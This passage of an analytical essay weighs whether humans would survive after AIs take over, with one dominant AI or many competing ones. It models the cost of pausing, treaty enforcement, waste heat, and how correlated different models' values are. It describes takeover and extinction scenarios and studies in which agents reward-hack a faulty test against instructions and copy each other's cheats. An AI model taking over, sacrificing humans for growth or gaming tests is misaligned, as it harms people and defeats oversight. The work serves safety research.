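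Greenblatt puts slightly more weight on these kinds of trade than on kindness. A dominant AI is well placed to make them because it can wait a very long time for what it gets in return and would receive all of it. But the AI would have to accept the reasoning, which Greenblatt admits isn't obvious.

Soares sees no reason why distant civilisations would choose to spend their resources on rescuing humans when they could use them for endless other things. Another critic of Greenblatt points out that if making AI safe is very hard, few civilisations will have managed it, and those few will have little to offer.

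Even a willing alien buyer might not save anyone now alive, because an AI could store scans of people's brains and sell those. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, in the book's supplement, calls such a sale the most plausible way for humans to survive after superintelligence, though not a happy one. On the 300-year horizon it would still look like extinction, because no human would be alive, in body or as a running upload, until the aliens switched one on, perhaps millions of years later.

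### How slight concern could fail

An AI with no rivals would lack some of the ordinary reasons for haste. People and companies discount the future partly because they might die, go bankrupt or lose their property before it arrives, and a secure AI runs few of those risks. But it might still want things soon. Greenblatt notes that several kinds of preference could have the same effect without looking like impatience. For example, an AI that mainly wanted to complete some project on Earth could consider a month's delay a serious loss even if it expected to last for billions of years.

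A second danger is that the AI never gets round to acting on such a small aim. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never pursue extremely small aims well when these are unrelated to their main business, because the effort of attending to them outweighs the benefit. A billionth of a $50,000 salary is a two-hundredth of a cent, and nobody budgets amounts that small. But a billionth of the world economy would pay for an employee or two, and an AI civilisation could put a very capable team on the problem. Greenblatt therefore thinks this kind of neglect is plausible but unlikely.

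Neglect is more worrying than that suggests, because people need shelter or protected land before industry ruins the planet. If an AI waited a century to consider providing them, everyone would already be dead.

An AI's slight concern for humans could also be outweighed by a stronger wish about humans or about Earth. Humans are prominent in any AI's training, so it might come to want something specific from them, such as constant approval, and remake them to get it. It might also dislike them. Christiano's own reasoning applies here, because if killing people gains an AI almost nothing, a tiny wish to be rid of them could determine what it does as easily as a tiny wish to keep them.

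One critic of Greenblatt made the same point about Earth. An AI that acts on small motives might also want to make the planet beautiful, maximise its economic output, or fill it with another sort of intelligent life. Like any AI that wants Earth itself, it could still keep people alive elsewhere. Greenblatt also doubts that an AI would keep wanting something so particular about the humans now alive after reflection. But Habryka makes much the same argument about kindness, and it isn't clear why reflection would remove the harmful wishes and leave the kind ones.

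If the AI still had a harmful wish, Greenblatt doesn't expect slight concern for humans to outweigh it. Human survival would probably have to be one of the AI's main aims.

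## How competition changes the cost

A single dominant AI can wait because nobody else will take the resources it leaves alone. If an AI with rivals pauses while they keep building, they may take a large part of the land, the metals and eventually the asteroids that it would otherwise have owned.

### How much a pause could lose

Take two AIs that start with equal amounts of industry, and suppose that each one's output doubles every $T$ months. One of them stops growing for $d$ months to move people into shelters, and in that time the other multiplies its output by $2^{d/T}$. If both then grow at the same rate, the ratio between them never changes, and the AI that paused is left with

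$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{d/T}}$$

of the total.

| Output doubles every | Share after a 2-day pause | Share after a 1-month pause | Share after a 1-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 49.9% | 48.6% | 33% |
| 6 months | 49.8% | 47% | 20% |
| 1 month | 49% | 33% | 0.02% |
| A quarter of a month | 45% | 6% | almost nothing |

Even in the top row, the loss from pausing is too large for an AI that cares only slightly about human survival. At about the growth rate Binder calculated, a month's pause takes the AI from 50% to 48.6% of the total, so it ends up with nearly 3% less than it would have had. A sole owner's proportional loss would be less than a billionth as large. A competing AI willing to give up only a billionth of its resources for human survival would refuse to pause.

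Losing 3% would not ruin an AI, though, and one that cared a fair amount about people might accept the loss. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt gives perhaps a 30% chance that AIs that had taken over would be willing to give up more than a thousandth of their resources for human survival. That willingness would be more than enough to keep humans alive if a single AI owned everything. An AI with competitors would need to value human survival at about 30 times that minimum, even if output doubled only once a year.

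The table treats the length of the pause as fixed, which makes fast growth look disastrous. That assumption is right if sheltering people takes the same number of weeks however much industry is available. If industrial capacity is the bottleneck, a faster-growing economy finishes sooner and the doubling time cancels out. An AI that sets aside a fraction $s$ of its capacity for people, and keeps growing with the rest, ends up with a share of $(1-s)/(2-s)$ at any growth rate.

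Growing everyone's food under lamps, for example, would take about a tenth of the power in a world economy 40 times the size of today's. If one of two equal rivals supplied all of that power, it would give up a fifth of its own and hold 44% of what remained. If one of ten equal rivals did so, it would have no power left. But if all ten contributed a tenth of their power, none would fall behind the others.

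### Unable to afford it, or unable to stop the others

Competition among AIs can kill people even if some of the AIs would like to save them. Any AI that tried to spare humans might fall too far behind its competitors. Or an AI might be able to spare them with little disadvantage, but have no way to stop the others from ruining the planet.

Greenblatt makes an exception for uncoordinated industrial races, in which competition could keep AIs from sparing humans. He also considers AIs that don't want to expand quickly, perhaps because they dislike change. If some of the powerful AIs do want fast expansion, he expects it to happen unless the AIs coordinate or the reluctant ones fight to prevent it.

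Restraint by one AI does little to protect a shared climate. If one of two equal rivals stopped growing, the other would still produce as much waste heat as the pair would have, one doubling later. If nine of ten equal rivals stopped, the tenth would need about 3.3 extra doublings to match what all ten would have produced, which would take a little over three years if output doubles annually.

One AI can feed and cool people inside a sealed shelter whatever its rivals do to the air outside, provided that they don't attack the shelter or take its power supply. An AI that has the resources to help but can't control its rivals might therefore save many people even if the planet becomes uninhabitable. To keep the planet habitable as well, it would need either its rivals' consent or enough force to overrule them. How much force is enough depends on how hard attack and defence turn out to be.

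### The Production Web

The best-known story about a race of this kind is Critch's Production Web, from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It begins with technology companies selling office software that reads a firm's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their work. Firms that don't use it fall behind, so almost every industry adopts it.

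Automated firms in construction, materials, property and utilities start trading mostly with one another. Factories whose robots can build nearly anything join them, and the group can soon run without outside supplies. Within a few years, machines replace most of the workers, who leave with generous payments. Goods become very cheap, which makes it hard to prove in court that the firms are doing harm. The firms also stop using ordinary money, so regulators lose track of them.

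Eventually everyone realises that the firms are pursuing something incompatible with human survival. By then the firms' sites are well defended, and people depend on the firms for basic needs. The firms no longer have to keep humans happy, and they gradually use up or destroy the farmland, water and oxygen.

Critch then changes the details, but humans die in every version. In one, software replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate fast enough to keep up, and governments demand regular reports on the firms' spending. But some countries relax their rules to attract the firms and their economies boom, so stricter countries have to relax theirs too or lose influence.

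Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends to reach the same end whichever participants carry out the steps. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant: if someone wanders off, the others keep going, and the straggler usually catches up. Shutting down or repairing a single firm in the Production Web would similarly achieve little, because a competitor would take over its business. Critch would therefore try to reduce the competitive pressure and also give each AI a strong preference against human extinction.

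In the fastest version, self-running organisations have factories that build more factories. Each factory takes about six hours to assemble and produces five more every day until its resources run out, so the number doubles in a little over nine hours. If one of two equal organisations paused for a day, it would have 14% of their combined total by this formula. Critch takes no position on whether growth could really be that fast.

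These are stories, not forecasts, and they don't estimate how strong the competitive pressure would be. Their main claim is that competition selects for whoever produces fastest, whatever else the producers want. This is plausible where faster production wins a firm more customers or territory, but less so where a firm can fall a little behind and survive, as many slow and inefficient companies do today. Researchers also disagree about whether firms like those in the stories, which people nominally own, count as misaligned.

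### War between AIs

War gives an AI a much better reason to hurry than commerce does. A firm may still do very well after falling 3% behind its rivals, but an army might lose everything. Christiano thinks conflict between AIs is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI at war with an equal might have to build as fast as possible, or seize resources that people need, even if it would rather leave people alone.

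Soares replied that he didn't particularly expect drawn-out fights over resources. He suspected that he and Christiano disagreed about how hard it would be for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage and so cut such a fight short. His doubt that rivalry would last is no reason to think that a lasting rivalry would be safe for people.

### Hanson's wildfire

The economist Robin Hanson worked out a mathematical version of this worry long before anyone applied it to AI companies. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, imagines colonists spreading from star to star. A colony builds up resources $R$ and then launches ships that cost $C$ each. Only one ship in $A$ survives the journey, so the average number of new colonies that each colony could found is

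$$G = \frac{R}{C A}$$

if the stars ahead are empty.

If $G$ is above 1 at the frontier, the colonists there have a surplus, and some of them can use it to spread faster, by launching earlier or flying further. They claim the next empty stars, since Hanson assumes that nobody enforces property rights and the first to arrive keeps the star. Others can overtake them in the same way until the surplus is gone and $G$ equals 1. From then on, each frontier colony only just replaces itself.

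A colony that diverted resources to other goals, such as looking after the natives, would fall behind. Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched.

Hanson showed in two cases that colonists with these preferences wouldn't leave their original solar system in earnest until growth there had begun to slow. This is worrying for the home planet, because an AI economy that behaved this way would use up the fast-growing opportunities near Earth before it put much effort into settling other star systems.

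However, the model needs a lot of time, because selection works on colonies over many generations. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out that Hanson's colonists go through many generations because they travel short distances. Ships that fly straight to distant targets would go through only a few, so competition might shape their behaviour differently. On Earth, waste heat reaches the worst danger level after 12 doublings, which leaves little time for slow producers to die out. But AIs might copy whoever was winning, or want rapid growth from the start.

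Hanson also leaves out property rights and other kinds of coordination, and says that later work should include them. This is a large omission when comparing many AIs with one, because rivals would need to coordinate. Ten years later, in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson concluded that how our descendants treat the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

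### When falling behind matters less

The formula for two rivals assumes that a gap between them lasts forever, but real leads often shrink. A rival that paused could copy the leader's inventions, or catch up when the leader ran short of land or metal.

Secure property would help even more. If two AIs each owned half of the Earth and half of the sky, and neither could take anything from the other, one that paused for a month would finish developing its share one month later. It would lose about as little as a sole owner would. The large losses in the table apply only to things that belong to whoever reaches them first, or to territory that a stronger neighbour can seize.

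Most of what the AIs could gain lies off Earth, so a lead on Earth matters mainly if it becomes a lead in space. A lead on Earth might not help an AI reach the most distant resources first. In a reply to Hanson, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined a civilisation that wants to fill the universe with happy lives competing against one that wants only to spread. The first can send out equally fast ships, with instructions to create the happy lives later.

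Shulman suggests that carrying these instructions might slow the ships by a trillionth. Over a journey of 10 billion light years, they would fall behind by about four light days, and ordinary accidents such as collisions would matter far more. A month's head start is only about eight times that gap, so accidents would probably outweigh it too. But if the rival used that month to seize the solar system, the AI that paused might never get to launch its ships.

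Hanson largely accepted Shulman's point, but said the patient colonists would have to start with a large part of the frontier and compete as hard as everyone else until the race was nearly over. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control.

An AI that plans to compete first and be kind later would not save people who are already alive, because they live on Earth, where the competition starts. It could fill a distant galaxy with happy people in a few billion years, but its factories would have killed everyone on Earth long before then. To save the present population, a competing AI has to make its sacrifice in the first few decades, when falling behind is likely to matter most.

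### What a binding agreement would do

If both rivals pause for the same month, each still ends up with half of everything and loses about 17 trillionths of what it could have reached. A binding agreement would therefore bring the loss from sparing humans back to the level that a sole owner faces, and two AIs that each cared slightly about people would both want to sign it.

The agreement could work even if only one AI cared whether humans survived, because the others would want very little in compensation. Suppose several equally powerful AIs are all patient, and one would give up a billionth of its resources to keep humans alive. It could make up for everyone's losses from a month's delay if there were no more than about 60 AIs. Impatient rivals would want far more. Some might also demand more than they would lose, since they would know that the AI that cared had something to protect.

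An agreement between AIs protects humans only if human survival is one of its terms. The three organisations that divide up the Earth in the fastest version of the Production Web leave humans out of their treaty, and people die just as they would have without it. A commenter on Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's draft suggested that AIs might make agreements they cannot break, with terms that reflect how powerful each party is. People with no power would need one of the parties to bargain for them.

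An agreement would be easiest to enforce in a slow race. Suppose the AIs can't bind themselves completely, but each will start building again as soon as it catches the other cheating. If catching it takes a week and output doubles every year, the honest side ends up with 49.7% of the total, so it risks little. If output doubles every month, it ends up with 46%. If factories double in nine hours, it ends up with almost nothing. AIs would therefore find it hardest to trust one another to keep an agreement in the fastest races, where they need one most.

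The deal would also have to include nearly everyone who could overheat the planet. Based on the waste-heat figures, one holdout among ten equal rivals would cancel out the others' restraint within a few years, unless the other nine used their combined strength to stop it.

### A parallel among AI companies

AI companies already face a mild version of this problem. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used to promise to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, and to pause if necessary. In February 2026 it dropped the promise to pause unilaterally.

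Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a collective action problem. It warns that if one developer paused to improve its safety measures while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

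Under the policy, Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparably capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, Anthropic will wait until it matches their standard. An AI would lose very little by pausing under similar conditions, when it has no close rivals or its rivals accept the same restraint.

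In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) cited competition as well as tests too ambiguous to show whether a model was dangerous, a political climate hostile to regulation, and security standards that a company might be unable to meet alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, notes that the company did not weaken any of its existing safeguards.

In November 2026, Anthropic put off training its next model until January, a delay of at least six weeks, and urged its rivals to do the same (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Its share price rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). So a company in a close race can withstand some delay, even without an agreement.

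Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom. But he argues that a responsible company can lead others to improve, because talented recruits choose it and rivals copy what attracted them. He still wants laws that limit the pace for everyone. However, AI-run firms that no longer needed human staff, customers or investors would not have to behave well to attract them.

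### Races that some parties want

Agreements work best when everyone would rather not be racing. In a 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished these races from deeper conflicts in which one party's values give it an advantage. In an arms race, for instance, both sides would usually prefer to have smaller arsenals and spend the money on other things. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced civilisations could avoid many such races by coordinating.

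He is more worried about what he calls locusts, AIs that want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. An AI that wants resources to make paperclips has a reason to sign a treaty against wasting them. But a locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and wouldn't consider that wasteful. Offering it a larger share of the universe in exchange for a month's delay might not help, because speed is part of what it wants.

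Locusts are an extreme case, and Carlsmith leaves open how realistic they are. But an AI could have an edge without being one. It might be willing to lie and steal when others weren't, or spend less time thinking about whether its plans were right. Carlsmith also points out that caring about humans could be a handicap, because an AI that protects fragile biological creatures has a weakness its rivals don't share.

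The usual answer is to prevent such AIs from being built or from becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this, but he finds the necessary control frightening because it could turn into tyranny or leave civilisation permanently stagnant. An authority able to police every AI would have much of the power of a single dominant AI, and people's survival would depend on its values in much the same way. Without such an authority, a large and varied population of AIs is more likely than a small one to include at least a few that want the race to continue.

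## How the number of AIs changes the chance that some are friendly

If a large population of AIs is likely to include a few that refuse to stop racing, it is also likely to include a few that want to keep people alive. The statistical case for a multipolar world depends on these friendly AIs.

In a thought experiment by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, each new AI has a 10% chance of being friendly. A single dominant AI would therefore probably be unfriendly, while a large population would probably include some friendly AIs, about a tenth of the total. Having many AIs helps humans only if that tenth can protect everyone.

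Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think that a "critical mass" of friendly AIs could be enough, even if most AIs are unfriendly. They add that humans might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

### One draw or ten

Suppose there are $N$ AIs, and each is friendly with probability $p$, independently of the others. If human survival depends only on how many of them are friendly, the probability of extinction is

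$$\begin{aligned} \text{one dominant AI:} &\quad 1-p \\ \text{many AIs, one friendly AI can save everyone:} &\quad (1-p)^N \\ \text{many AIs, one unfriendly AI can kill everyone:} &\quad 1-p^N \end{aligned}$$

Which of the last two cases is closer to the truth depends mainly on how hard it is to defend the planet. In cases between them, several AIs must be friendly, but not all. With ten AIs, the probability of extinction is as follows.

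| Friendly AIs needed, out of ten | $p$ = 0.1 | $p$ = 0.5 | $p$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.1% | almost 0 |
| 2 | 74% | 1% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 93% | 5% | almost 0 |
| 5 | 99.8% | 38% | 0.01% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 95% | 7% |
| 9 | almost 100% | 99% | 26% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 99.9% | 65% |
| One dominant AI, for comparison | 90% | 50% | 10% |

When friendly AIs are rare ($p$ = 0.1), ten AIs are safer than one only if one or two friendly ones are enough to prevent extinction. When friendly AIs are common ($p$ = 0.9), ten are safer unless at least nine must be friendly. The number needed can matter more than how likely each AI is to be friendly. With ten AIs that are each probably unfriendly, the risk of extinction is 35% if one friendly AI can save everyone. With ten that are each probably friendly, the risk is 65% if one unfriendly AI can kill everyone.

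*Multipolar AI is Underrated* favours having many AIs, but it concedes that advanced biotechnology and cyberattacks could let many parties threaten civilisation, and that some AI might always be trying to take over. In those cases, a single unfriendly AI might be enough. New AIs would also keep arriving unless someone stopped them. Even if each had a 99% chance of being friendly, there would be a 63% chance that at least one in a group of a hundred was unfriendly.

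### When a certain share must be friendly

Suppose instead that humans survive if at least a share $s$ of the AIs is friendly. The probability of extinction is then the chance of falling short:

$$P(\text{extinction}) = \sum_{k < sN} \binom{N}{k} p^k (1-p)^{N-k}$$

As $N$ grows, the friendly share settles close to $p$, so extinction becomes very unlikely if $p$ is above $s$ and almost certain if $p$ is below $s$. With a hundred AIs and $p$ at 0.1, the risk of extinction is about 2% if at least five AIs must be friendly to prevent it, and 99.8% if at least twenty must be.

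A large population of AIs therefore mostly reduces the role of luck, which is good for humans only if the odds already favour them. If AIs usually turn out badly and a small friendly minority can't protect people, a single AI at least offers a 10% chance of survival. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly concede that if lasting conflict between AIs were likely enough, humanity might do better to take its chances with a single AI.

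The arguments so far are only about the number of AIs, but AIs won't be equally powerful. One friendly AI among ten is much less useful if it owns only a thousandth of the industry.

### Ten copies are one draw

The formulas also assume that each AI's values are independent of the others'. This assumption is probably the weakest part of the statistical case. Training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so a world with a million AIs might contain only a handful of separately trained models. Failed training runs are expensive, so rival developers also have a reason to imitate whatever worked for the leader. Once AIs help design their successors, they may pass on their flaws too. But companies adapt the same model to very different jobs, which could change its values as well as its skills.

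A simple way to include similarity is to suppose that, with probability $c$, all the AIs share one draw, and that otherwise each has its own. The risk is then a weighted average:

$$P(\text{extinction}) = c\,(1-p) + (1-c) \times (\text{risk with independent AIs})$$

In this model, $c$ is also the correlation between any two AIs' friendliness. With ten AIs, it gives these results.

| Correlation $c$ | Risk if one friendly AI can save everyone ($p$ = 0.1) | Risk if one unfriendly AI can kill everyone ($p$ = 0.9) |
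|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.25 | 49% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 38% |
| 0.75 | 76% | 24% |
| 1 | 90% | 10% |

The more similar the AIs are, the closer the risk in a multipolar world comes to the risk with a single AI, whether that is higher or lower. Ten perfect copies count as one draw. Similarity is therefore bad for humans if one friendly AI would be enough to protect them, but good for them if one bad AI would be fatal. It also limits how much adding more AIs can reduce the risk. With $c$ at 0.5 and $p$ at 0.1, even a million AIs could not bring the risk below 45%.

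*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) applies nearly the same model to AI errors and shows that the correlation between pairs does not determine how often a whole group fails. Suppose the chance of an AI being friendly varies between possible futures: close to zero in most, close to one in a few, and somewhere in between in the rest. The average can still be 10% and the correlation 0.5, but under one standard distribution of this kind, the chance that all ten AIs are unfriendly is 74% rather than 62%.

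### Do different models make the same mistakes?

No existing AI has had to choose between its own industrial growth and human survival, so nobody has measured how correlated friendliness is across AIs. Researchers have measured whether models from different companies make the same mistakes, which is easier to test.

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the more accurate models made similar mistakes even when different companies had built them.

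Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked a GPT, a Claude and a Grok model to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 \times 0.56} \approx 1.4$$

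With the same correlation, adding more judges could never raise the effective number above 1.8. Hossain and colleagues warn that this number measures lost statistical information and doesn't predict how accurately a group would vote. If friendliness were as correlated as these errors, which is only a guess, the 35% risk in the table would rise to about 66%.

In the same experiments, the leading models shared few errors with smaller, weaker ones (a correlation of 0.07), so mixing the two groups roughly doubled the effective number of judges. This added variety is not very reassuring, because the weaker models would presumably have the least power to protect anyone in an economy of competing AIs.

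Chen tested how often every model fails at once. All 67 models, from 21 providers, got the same 17 of 330 maths problems wrong. That is about 5%, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. The models never all failed the same multiple-choice science question, but when Chen removed the answer options from 79 of those questions, all the models got the same ten wrong. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests may hide how much the models have in common.

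The evidence is mixed. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that programs written by stronger models failed in more distinct ways than those written by weaker models. But even the least similar pair of models failed together more often than expected by chance, and programs from a single model tended to fail on the same inputs.

Some measurements probably exaggerate how much AIs share the same flaws. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. But forecasters who all sensibly give an event a 10% chance will all be wrong in the same direction if it happens, because of bad luck rather than a shared flaw.

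### Do they have the same values?

Evidence about values is more relevant, but more mixed. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten American and Chinese models 3,000 dilemmas based on Reddit posts. Each possible action expressed a different value, such as security or benevolence. The models' overall priorities were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair, compared with -0.79 to 0.98 between pairs of human participants.

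Part of that contrast comes from random variation, which is much larger in the human results because each person answered little more than a hundred queries, while most models answered 75,000 each. But *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion by comparing 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered an international survey. The models clustered more tightly than any human population, although smaller open models were more scattered. *Utility Engineering* (2025) also reports that models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger.

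Models differ more when two good principles conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 such conflicts and found that twelve leading models disagreed substantially in more than 70,000 of them. For example, Claude models tended to put ethical responsibility first, while OpenAI's models and Grok favoured efficiency.

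Chandak, Alkin and colleagues gave 12 models and 25 American physicians the same 50 medical dilemmas (*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, 2026). They found no significant difference in how varied the two groups' priorities were. Four of the models each gave patient autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

These results are compatible, because models can share broad priorities and still disagree about close calls. Letting everyone die to gain a month of growth is not a close call by ordinary moral standards, so the broad similarity may be the better guide to friendliness. It is still a weak guide. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.3 between the values that models professed in a questionnaire and the ones they acted on in the dilemmas. Professed values are an even weaker guide to what an AI would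 do with real power.

### Cheating that spreads

AIs that start out different could also become more alike by watching one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so correct code always failed it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. A cheating agent wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test required, although its instructions forbade this.

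When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams whose members could read one another's earlier submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent could see the code of six neighbours, but no label showed whether that code had passed. Where honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

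In an economy of competing AIs, the equivalent of an accepted cheat might be a firm that broke a pollution agreement and visibly profited. If other firms copied it, one unfriendly AI could do far more damage than it could with its own share of industry alone. Counting the AIs that were friendly at the start would then underestimate the danger.

However, cheating on a test is much less serious than abandoning human survival. The agents may have copied the cheat partly because it showed them how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. The cheating also often didn't last. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that hadn't, but the difference nearly vanished when a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

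Good behaviour also spread to some extent. In the networks where honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached 12% instead of 30%. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, which suggests that friendly AIs would need to object early.

Fourteen of the 17 experiments used copies of one OpenAI model, so most of the results show how a habit spreads among near-identical AIs. When Vaid tried other models, most also copied the cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A population with several such models would be harder to corrupt than one made of copies of one model.

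## Whether a friendly minority could keep Earth habitable

Suppose friendly AIs hold 10% of the world's industry, AIs that don't care about people hold the other 90%, and output doubles every year. If the friendly AIs stopped building altogether, the others would reach any given level of total output about eight weeks later than all the AIs would have together. To keep Earth habitable, the friendly AIs would therefore have to restrain the others as well as themselves.

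Keeping Earth habitable would be hard for a friendly minority because everyone shares the air and the climate. The defenders can't wall off the air that people breathe, so they have to find and limit every large polluter, while each polluter only has to carry on with what it was already doing. If 1% of the world's industry escaped control, it would need 6.6 doublings to make up for everything the defenders had stopped, and if 0.01% escaped, it would need 13.3. Each tenfold improvement in enforcement therefore gains about 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years, and the enforcement has to continue for as long as anyone still wants to grow.

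Blocking sunlight to offset the waste heat wouldn't work for long either. Waste heat of 42 watts per square metre, enough to make large areas unlivable, equals about 18% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, so a sunshade would have to block that share to offset it. If the heat kept doubling every year, the shade would have to block all the sunlight within two and a half years.

### Copying what works

AI researchers who are hopeful about competition often rely on the strategy-stealing assumption. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous one that would gain them a similar amount of flexible influence. Flexible influence means money, computers, land and anything else useful for many purposes. The name comes from game theory, where the second player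 in certain symmetric games can't have a guaranteed win, because the first player could use the same strategy.

If the assumption holds, friendly AIs that start with 10% of the world's resources can expect to keep about 10%. That share wouldn't keep Earth habitable, because the AIs with the other 90% could still overheat it, though it would be a good result if the AIs were dividing up galaxies. If the friendly AIs copied the fastest growers, their own factories would also add a tenth of the heat. In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai points out that the assumption helps only if flexible influence can get people most of what they really want, which may be false when time is short. The survival of people now alive is such a case, because influence gained after the planet becomes unlivable would come too late to save them.

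The assumption could also be false. An AI that needs only electricity and metal can exploit the weakness that Carlsmith describes by disrupting food supplies or fouling the air, without much harm to itself. It can also threaten to do these things, and the threat works only on those who care about people. An AI that doesn't mind a small chance of wrecking the climate has another advantage, because it can take profitable gambles that a friendly AI would refuse.

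Scruples can slow an AI's growth too. A friendly AI might check its plans with people, obey laws that others ignore and build around farmland. If this stretched its doubling time to 13 months while the other AIs' stayed at 12, its share would fall from 10% to about 6% in ten years, which is roughly when waste heat would make large areas unlivable. With a doubling time of 18 months, its share would fall to about 1%.

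Wei Dai thinks staying under human control conflicts with competing well. An AI that respects its users' wishes may have to respect their mistakes, and users can't copy a subtle strategy they don't understand. Christiano replied that the AI would act on what people would want after reflection, which includes gaining resources and keeping people in charge of them. It could therefore use strategies its users couldn't have thought of. Other readers still found it unclear how this would work, and the exchange didn't settle the matter. Christiano also worries that people will hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time.

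### Why good AIs might fail to stop bad ones

Byrnes (2022), in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, is much more pessimistic. (An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) Byrnes argues that powerful good AGIs would often fail to stop bad ones, because attacking may be easier than defending, people may not trust the good AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. Preventing bad AGIs from being built is another problem. Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough.

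The remaining options are extreme. Someone could forcibly prevent anyone from building AGI, or rely on friendly AGIs that humans cannot correct or switch off. After a catastrophe, survivors could build an enormous defence system against all AGIs. Byrnes thinks people are unlikely to take any of these measures, and that a flawed attempt could be disastrous.

Byrnes is concerned with out-of-control AGIs in general, some of which might hide. Large polluters would be easier to find, because an industry big enough to heat the planet is visible from space, but the friendly AIs would still have to stop them.

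A friendly minority might not have the legal right to protect the planet. A security company can protect its clients' computers but has little right to touch anyone else's. Police usually have to wait for a crime, and their authority ends at the border. An army can cross the border, but the other side may treat that as war. A factory that helps to overheat the planet might break no law, and if there were enough political support to change the law, governments could have limited the factory before anyone built it. Obeying the law brings some advantages, such as public money and help from the authorities, but a ruthless AI could steal money and ignore borders.

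Defenders usually plan for failure by using several layers of protection. If three layers each fail 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, all three fail together only 0.1% of the time. If the same flaw defeats all three, they fail together 10% of the time. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this approach for alignment techniques and stresses that its success depends on how correlated the failures are. Layers designed by near-identical AIs could easily share such a flaw.

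The layers of defense also have to cover every route to disaster. If an attacker could win by any of five routes, and each is guarded by three independent layers that each fail 10% of the time, the total risk is about 0.5%. If one of the routes has only a single layer, the total rises to about 10%. A defender that loses in one field can lose everything if winning that field is enough to take over. That is true almost by definition, so the disagreement is about how many such fields there are. Strength in one field can often make up for weakness in another, but people need breathable air, water, food and tolerable temperatures all at once.

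### The case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, thinks this pessimism underestimates defenders. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) criticises the ending of that forecast in which everyone dies. A dominant AI spreads factories and solar panels over the prairies and icecaps for about three months, then kills almost all people with engineered diseases because they are in the way. Buterin objects that the leading AI's powers grow enormously while everyone else's defences barely improve, even though the forecast expects cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn the world's fields into factories by 2030, the second strongest should be able to fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

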